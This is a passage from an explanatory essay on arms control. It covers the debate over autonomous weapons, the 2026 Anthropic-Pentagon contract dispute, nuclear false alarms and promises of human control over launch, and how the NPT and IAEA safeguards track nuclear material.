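The directive fits a broader view that autonomous weapons need careful testing and legal review but no treaty of their own. Supporters argue that the law of war already governs every attack, whatever the weapon, so using a machine in a town is already illegal if it cannot tell soldiers from civilians there. They see no reason to prohibit a machine that can make that distinction.

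Supporters of treating autonomous weapons as ordinary arms also argue that autonomy is a feature of many weapons, not a kind of weapon. Homing torpedoes and missile-defence guns have had some autonomy for decades, and a careless ban that included those guns could leave a ship's crew defenceless against missiles.

Missile-defence guns are a good objection to a total ban, but the main proposals in Geneva would permit them. The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because experts disagree about whether existing law lets an attacker aim at a whole class of targets. The Pentagon's own practice also counts against treating autonomous weapons as entirely ordinary, because it requires approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, which an artillery piece does not need.

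### Arkin's case for machines over soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a humanitarian argument for this view, most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He thinks machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

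A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether an approaching man is armed. It does not want revenge for a dead friend. Arkin also expects machines to be less likely to force new information to fit an existing belief, as the crew of the *Vincennes* seem to have done with the Iranian airliner. He designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against coded rules and blocks any that breaks them. But he opposed fielding such robots before they outperform people, and supported a moratorium in the meantime.

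The United States made a similar case to the CCW in March 2018, arguing in a paper that weapons with automated targeting could strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". It also noted that an uncrewed machine has less need to shoot immediately in self-defence.

Arkin is right about the soldiers' failings, which the survey shows, but nobody has published comparable evidence that autonomous weapons do better in war. Machines have become much better at recognising objects since 2009, so his prediction is more plausible where the robot has to identify tanks or rifles. Recognising a surrender is harder, and the ethical governor cannot apply the rule against shooting people who surrender unless the robot recognises that they are surrendering.

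Remotely piloted drones are also an alternative to autonomous weapons. Their crews sit far from danger and, unlike frightened soldiers, can wait just as a robot can. Software can improve the crew's aim or warn them about nearby civilians, and still leave the choice of target to a person. Most of the humanitarian benefits are therefore available without autonomous weapons. The case for removing the person is strongest where jamming cuts the radio link or an attack leaves only seconds to respond.

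### Walsh's reply about new uses

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, objects that armies would use autonomous weapons in new ways. Arkin compares a robot with a soldier doing the same job, but a government might send robots where it would never risk troops, keep them searching for days, or fight wars it would otherwise avoid.

Autonomous weapons can make fewer errors per attack than soldiers and still do more harm if they attack more often. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill civilians in 40 of them, an error rate of 4 per cent. Autonomous weapons with half that error rate carry out 5,000 attacks and wrongly kill civilians in 100. At 2 per cent, the number of such attacks rises whenever the weapons carry out more than twice as many attacks as the soldiers did.

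Autonomous weapons could still kill fewer civilians overall if precise drones replaced artillery barrages on towns, or if the extra attacks ended a war sooner. Walsh's point shows only that a lower error rate is not enough to prove they would. Pentagon officials review whether a weapon works as its commanders intend, but the directive does not require them to estimate how many more attacks the weapon would make possible.

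### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A supplier can also restrict what the military does with its products. Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

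Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology of the dispute from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

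Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts ruled differently. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

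The Washington court ruled on the risk posed by a supplier and did not decide whether AI should choose targets. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. An army also has reason to worry about software that its maker could change during a war. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when no US law prohibits autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, but it could not change Anthropic's terms without the company's agreement.

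The directive's wording also affects OpenAI's reported contract, whose clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires "human control". The directive requires "human judgment", so a strict reader could conclude that the department's main policy on the subject never triggers the clause.

Anthropic's restriction was also narrow. The war on Iran began one day after Hegseth's deadline, and US forces used Claude within Maven. Because people approved the targets, a ban on autonomous warfare would not have covered that work. Trump's June memorandum later required that no company be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* links this provision to the dispute.

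### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes his plan to have soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs adapt drones together in fast cycles, on the model of Ukraine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January for naming the first commander and 1 October 2027 for beginning operations. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if the legislation does not come.

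The command's name is broader than the UN's term because it will handle uncrewed systems in general, many of which people pilot remotely. Its way of working could still make the directive hard to apply. A unit that updates its drones' software every week might change their targets or algorithms enough to need new approval each time. The Pentagon could then slow the updates, approve broad categories of change in advance or issue waivers. The mission statement Vincent quotes covers scale, cost and adaptation but does not mention human judgement.

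### What a national rule can do

A government can write a national rule without its rivals' consent and make it more detailed than most treaties. Pentagon officials can examine secret software, stop a weapon before it is built, and order changes when the technology changes. States in Geneva, by contrast, took a decade to reach a working characterization of autonomous weapons.

The directive restrains only the United States, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it does nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading to other countries. The United States tried to extend its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in November 2023. Governments that endorse the declaration commit to legal reviews, testing, training and oversight by senior officials. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and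 China had not. The declaration is not legally binding and has no means of checking whether states comply.

A treaty can bind several rivals at once and outlast a change of government, though a state may still withdraw or cheat. It can also reduce the pressure to match an opponent. American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The deputy secretary could then cite urgent military need and waive the senior review. A treaty would weaken that argument only if the competitors joined it and the United States could tell whether they were complying.

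## Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

Despite their rivalry, the nuclear powers have not let machines decide on a launch, even though a country under missile attack might have only minutes to respond. Several now publicly promise to leave that decision to people. The main argument for doing so is that computers have, on a few occasions, reported attacks that were not happening.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

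On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software for simulating an attack had somehow sent its output to the live display. The false warning also reached the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

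Officers checked the screens against the sensors. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that satellites could detect Soviet launches almost anywhere on Earth, while radars could spot missiles from submarines near the coast. Neither showed an attack. Low tension between the two countries also made officers sceptical, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

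NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. That was fast enough for missiles from Soviet territory, which satellites could detect 25 to 30 minutes before impact. It could have been too slow for missiles from submarines off the American coast, for which one warning system of the period gave only three to seven minutes' notice.

The next alarms came from a faulty part, probably a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message with the number of incoming missiles, normally a row of zeros, to check that the lines worked. The fault put 2s in place of some zeros. Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed on 3 June 1980:

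| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen also shows 200 missiles |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Threat Assessment Conference, a call for senior commanders |
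| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Three days later, the error appeared again while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft a second time.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. They could see on the same boards that no radar or satellite had detected anything. Podvig finds their conduct harder to explain, because nobody needed to convene senior commanders 24 minutes into the incident if everyone doubted the data. He concludes that people followed their checklists, which did not cover a display they distrusted, and that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

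One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the later date better, because the faulty chip behind the June alarm produced 2s.

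### Petrov's decision in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when its satellite system reported the launch of five American Minuteman missiles (UPI, 2019). Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

Minuteman missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only a few minutes, because his superiors needed the rest of the time to decide on a response. He reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

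Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and if he had reported a real attack, the Soviet leaders might still have waited for radar to confirm it. But they might have believed him, because relations with the United States were very bad that month after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Programmers could have given the computer a rule that five missiles were too few for a real attack, but they had not, and Petrov worked that out himself.

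### Why most warnings are false

A warning system runs constantly to detect something that almost never happens, so even a low error rate produces far more false warnings than real ones. According to a Senate report that Podvig cites, duty officers held between 1,500 and 2,000 routine conference calls a year in 1979 and 1980 about signals their sensors had picked up. Fewer than 100 of those signals a year looked like a possible threat to North America.

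Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor examines 2,000 harmless signals a year and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. Suppose also that it would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years. Over that period the sensor would give 2,000 false warnings and, almost certainly, one true one, so the chance that any given warning is real is about 1 in 2,000.

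Extra sensors help a great deal if they work independently. In the table, each one wrongly confirms one false warning in 100 and detects 99 per cent of real attacks.

| Sensors reporting an attack | False warnings in 1,000 years | Expected true warnings | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.05% |
| Two | 20 | 0.98 | 4.7% |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.97 | 83% |

When checking a warning of nuclear attack, having independent sources matters more than having many screens. In November 1979, displays at three command centres showed the same attack, but their agreement did not help confirm it because all three had the same source. The radars and satellites did not depend on that source and showed no attack, which was strong evidence of a false alarm.

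The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the warning. If the chance of an attack in the coming month rises to 1 in 10 during a severe crisis, a warning from the first sensor alone has a 37 per cent chance of being real. Officers would have good reason to take the warning seriously even though it would more likely be false than real, so the same malfunction is far more dangerous in a crisis than in calmer times.

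### Locks, keys and Perimeter

A coded lock called a "permissive action link" prevents a nuclear warhead from detonating until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly to stop an ally or a rogue officer from using one without permission. To launch Minuteman missiles, two officers in a bunker have to turn their keys together, and normally a second crew in another bunker has to do the same. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and uses a personal code to prove the order is genuine.

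These devices stop people from launching without authority. They can't stop a president who believes a false warning, because the president has the right code. Preventing that mistake depends on how reliable the warning is and how much time people have to question it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued that this protection weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching missiles during an attack, without waiting for confirmation that Soviet warheads had exploded. Critics of this policy want to take the Minuteman force off high alert, which would give people more time to discover an error.

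The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, a system it developed in the 1980s. Soviet planners feared that an American strike might kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter checked for conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If the conditions were met, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

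Perimeter is a partial exception because officers still had to launch the command rockets, though they would have been cut off from their leaders, with little information beyond the system's own readings. Blair was uneasy about leaving the order to so few people with so much automation. But leaders who trusted Perimeter could wait out a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter may have made a launch on a false alarm less likely, while adding the risk that the system or the officers would mistake a disaster for an attack. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

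### Promises about AI

For decades governments saw little need to say that people would decide on nuclear war, but AI changed that. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

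The 2022 promise is broader than the statement by Biden and Xi, which mentions only the decision itself. The promise also covers "informing" a decision, which includes warning and analysis, so it should rule out a system that reports an attack to the president without anyone checking. A president who ordered a launch because of a computer's false report would still have complied with the wording of the Biden-Xi statement.

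A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", but it did not pass. The defence authorisation act for 2025 instead contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

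Mexico then took the subject to the United Nations. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, which is not legally binding, calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

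None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, the three governments repeated their promise of human control but complained that the text contained too little about the benefits of AI. Pakistan thought the text left out risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear powers manage their arsenals.

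Russia raised deeper objections. In the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and argued that the discussion belonged mainly among nuclear powers. The resolution defines neither term, but a state can promise that a person will make the launch decision without settling what counts as AI, as China and the United States had done a year earlier. The resolution takes note of promises by four nuclear powers, not including Russia.

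The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did no better. InDepthNews reports that negotiators dropped the language on AI in nuclear command, which Russia alone had opposed in earlier drafts. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, largely because of a dispute over Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The passage on AI would therefore have failed even if Russia had accepted it.

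On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### The argument from accidents

All these promises assume that human control works. But the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will occasionally fail however careful their operators are, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads before anyone can work out what has happened. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can fail.

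The alarms of June 1980 fit this account well. The constant stream of zeros was meant to show that the lines worked, but it also made it possible for a faulty chip to cause a false warning of an attack. After the first alarm, engineers installed a program to catch the error, but it did not do so in time when the error recurred three days later.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, from the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Florida because operators were running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the report was false only when nothing exploded. Sagan also argued that military organisations learn too little from such events, because they tend to blame a cheap chip or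 a careless technician and leave the design of the system unchanged.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, extended the argument to AI in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). He concluded that many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents, and that assurances of "meaningful human control" are therefore "largely inadequate". Nuclear warning offers close to the best conditions for human control, with several command centres and separate sensors supporting a single decision. A commander supervising many drones would have far less help. If people struggled with nuclear warnings, they will probably struggle more with drones, and the experiments on deference to machines support this.

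Defenders of the nuclear system point out that it has worked. Brown told Carter that the safeguards were enough to prevent any offensive action based on false information. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Peter Huessy also rejects the claim that the false warnings nearly led to war. This seems right for 1980, since no bomber took off and starting an engine is easy to reverse.

The United States has had missile-warning radars since about 1960, and no false alarm has led to a nuclear launch in those 66 years. This record makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but it cannot show that the risk is acceptably low. Even if the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 66 years without a launch would have been about 52 per cent.

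A better answer to Maas is that accidents are a reason to improve human control rather than abandon it. Perrow's theory applies to software at least as much as to people, and a fully automatic launch system would have left nobody to doubt the screens in 1979. The theory also suggests that people need sensors that do not share a source, and enough time to consult them. Limits on where and how long an autonomous weapon may operate also help, because they contain an accident that nobody manages to stop. Maas's criticism holds for any government that presents a human operator as a guarantee against accidents, but a promise that a person will decide can still be worth having.

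Some governments hope that AI will reduce the danger. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, said in the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the text could have better explained how AI might lower the risk of nuclear war. A program that reliably recognised false alarms would be valuable, as the base-rate table suggests. But RSIS notes that developers have little data for training and testing one, so a program that does well in simulations may fail in a real emergency. Such a program could also make errors harder to find. In 1980 Strategic Air Command could ask NORAD what its sensors had seen. Podvig points out that asking might not resolve the doubt if an AI had produced the assessment and NORAD did not know how.

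### Why the same powers resist control over other weapons

The United States repeated its promise of "human control" over nuclear weapons in October 2025. Five months later, it refused to accept the same phrase in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition also weakened the November 2026 agreement.

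Governments accept human control of nuclear launch partly because it requires them to give up very little. No president wants a machine to take over the most important decision of the office, and that decision may never arise. Conventional forces, by contrast, may attack hundreds of targets a day, often through jamming that cuts the link to an operator. Requiring a person to judge each of those attacks would mean giving up speed and numbers that an opponent might keep.

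Nuclear and autonomous weapons also differ in who suffers from a mistake. A country that launched on a false alarm would probably face nuclear retaliation, so each side benefits from its own caution as well as its rival's. When an autonomous drone attacks the wrong vehicle, the victims are usually someone else's civilians or soldiers, and the state that sent it may lose only the drone.

The contrast is smaller than it appears, however, because the nuclear powers have accepted human control only in statements they wrote themselves. Most of them voted against the General Assembly's version, and nobody can check whether they keep their promises. The United States also objects to outside rules well beyond nuclear weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it opposed a broader resolution on military AI because the resolution might lead to "a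 global governance regime" for the technology. The Assembly adopted that resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

In *Taming the Terminator*, the legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang (2025) nevertheless recommends starting with narrow prohibitions on the most dangerous uses of AI, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, because a comprehensive agreement is unlikely. The nuclear powers could probably accept a ban on autonomous nuclear control more easily than any other, since it would formalise what most of them already say they do. But it would cover almost none of the weapons under discussion in Geneva.

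Even a narrow prohibition would need careful wording. Russia is testing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. A person would presumably order its launch, which would satisfy a rule that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the torpedo might then travel for days, and the rule would not require that anyone be able to recall it.

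## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the control of scarce materials

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the main agreement that limits how many countries have nuclear weapons. A promise to keep people in charge of launching the weapons does not do this. The treaty is workable because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can measure both. In 1946, American officials tried to use the same fact in a far more ambitious plan.

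### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal oversaw a US government study of how to control atomic energy. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that control was feasible because producing atomic energy required uranium. If atomic energy could come from "clay or iron", the report said, the problem would be "vastly more difficult".

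The consultants did not think inspection would be enough. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with it. Rivalry also gave every government a reason to cheat. The consultants proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Any government that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it planned to do with the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light". The authority would also do research, because otherwise its inspectors would soon know too little to recognise a new way to make a bomb.

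Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's atomic energy commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed swift punishment for violators, which no great power could block with its Security Council veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

This order of events favoured the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that an early step was a survey of Soviet uranium, for which Moscow would get nothing comparable. The United States could have learned where the uranium was and then abandoned the plan while keeping its bombs, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

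Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would stay. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, later condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly.

That objection was reasonable, but Moscow had a stronger reason to refuse. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he and Molotov added a call for international inspection to their position after American criticism and a Soviet scientist's warning that it looked weak. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own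 bomb. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the plan's chances, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

### The bargain of 1968

By the time governments agreed on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons too. The treaty divides its members into two classes. A country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 is a "nuclear-weapon state", and only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Article I forbids these five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them. All other members promise not to acquire any, and accept inspections.

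In return, the members without nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the members that have this technology agree to share it. All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has not joined either. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations still counts it among the 191 parties, because members have never settled whether it left lawfully. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

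The NPT is much closer to the system Oppenheimer's group rejected than to the one they proposed. Governments own their reactors and the plants that enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A new enrichment plant is therefore not a violation in itself, so inspectors have to establish whether anyone is diverting material from it.

### How inspectors keep track of the material

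The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, carries out the treaty's checks, which it calls safeguards. Each non-nuclear member of the treaty declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it. Inspectors compare the designs with the buildings, looking for features such as an extra pipe through which someone could draw off plutonium.

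The plant's operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. The amount missing equals the opening stock, plus what arrived, minus what left, minus the closing stock. If a store starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should hold 45 kg. If inspectors find 44.8 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 200 grams is due to measurement error or theft.

Accounting for all the material can be very difficult in large plants. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel and the measurement error is 1 per cent, the total could be wrong by 80 kg. The agency therefore also puts seals on containers and cameras in storage areas. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't need to measure its contents again.

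Finally, inspectors visit to count and weigh items, take samples and check the seals. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up microscopic traces of uranium. IAEA Bulletin (2022) lists power plants, uranium mines, enrichment plants and waste sites among the places they visit, sometimes at very short notice. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the board can report the state to the Security Council, but inspectors cannot force it to comply.

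The IAEA judges missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that the figure allows for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

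Inspectors also have to notice a diversion in time. The agency bases its goals for detection time on how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb part.

| Material | Time to make a bomb part | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
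| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the first two rows, a state could finish the part before the agency's detection deadline. But the times pessimistically assume that the state already has every secret workshop it needs, has rehearsed with dummy parts and has built the rest of the bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes this assumption from the agency's glossary.

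Accounting also cannot detect undeclared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret enrichment programme. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it. Inspectors have no access in North Korea. Hiroshima for Peace quotes the agency's statement that it has been unable to visit Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, since April 2009.

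States with nuclear weapons face much lighter checks. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only particular items and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan. In the five recognised nuclear states, it inspects facilities selected from those the states volunteer.

### Controls on suppliers

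India showed another gap in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, agree on lists of sensitive goods and generally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Each government enforces these rules through its own export laws, and no treaty binds the members to them.

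Suppliers can slow a weapons programme by restricting exports of items that few firms make, such as the high-strength steel and precision bearings for uranium centrifuges, but they cannot always stop it. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One of its suppliers was a factory in Malaysia. The network operated for years before Western governments broke it up.

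### Nine nuclear states, not twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Several others came close to having them or once had them. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states.

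Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he wanted support for a ban on nuclear tests, so the gap between 25 and nine overstates what anyone achieved. It is also hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the treaty. A country with no interest in the bomb loses little by joining, so few members would be likely to build one even if the treaty had no effect.

The historian Francis Gavin, in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), gives the United States much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because it protected allies such as West Germany and threatened to abandon others. American pressure helped to end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. In a statistical study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after they tried to account for states'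 motives for joining.

The two accounts are reasonably compatible. American pressure is more effective when a government has signed a promise and inspectors can show that it is cheating. Inspections also reassure a country that its neighbours are not building a bomb, which removes one reason to build its own. Iraq and Libya pursued nuclear weapons while members of the treaty, so the promise alone was not enough. But of the states that joined as non-nuclear members, only North Korea is known to have built a bomb.

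### The bargain in 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years, and the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail. The dispute over Iran concerned a statement in the draft that the country "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to Flatoff and Kimball, the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

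The United States accused Iran of refusing inspectors access and of enriching uranium beyond any civilian need, and both complaints concern the treaty's central bargain. But Iran's experience gives other governments a reason to doubt that membership will protect them. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iran's parliament was discussing withdrawal in November. Ten days later the chairman of its national security committee said parliament could quickly pass the necessary law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026).

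At the 2026 review conference, the five nuclear states disagreed about each other's arsenals but cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The NPT was originally limited to 25 years, but in 1995 the parties extended it without an end date. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the deletions included the principle that this extension does not entitle the five to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that other states would keep their side of the bargain regardless. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to reach consensus to the five states' resistance as well as the war in Iran.

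A failed conference leaves all the treaty's obligations in force and does not create new nuclear states, but it makes a similar bargain harder to recommend to countries that would be on the weaker side.

### What autonomous weapons are made of

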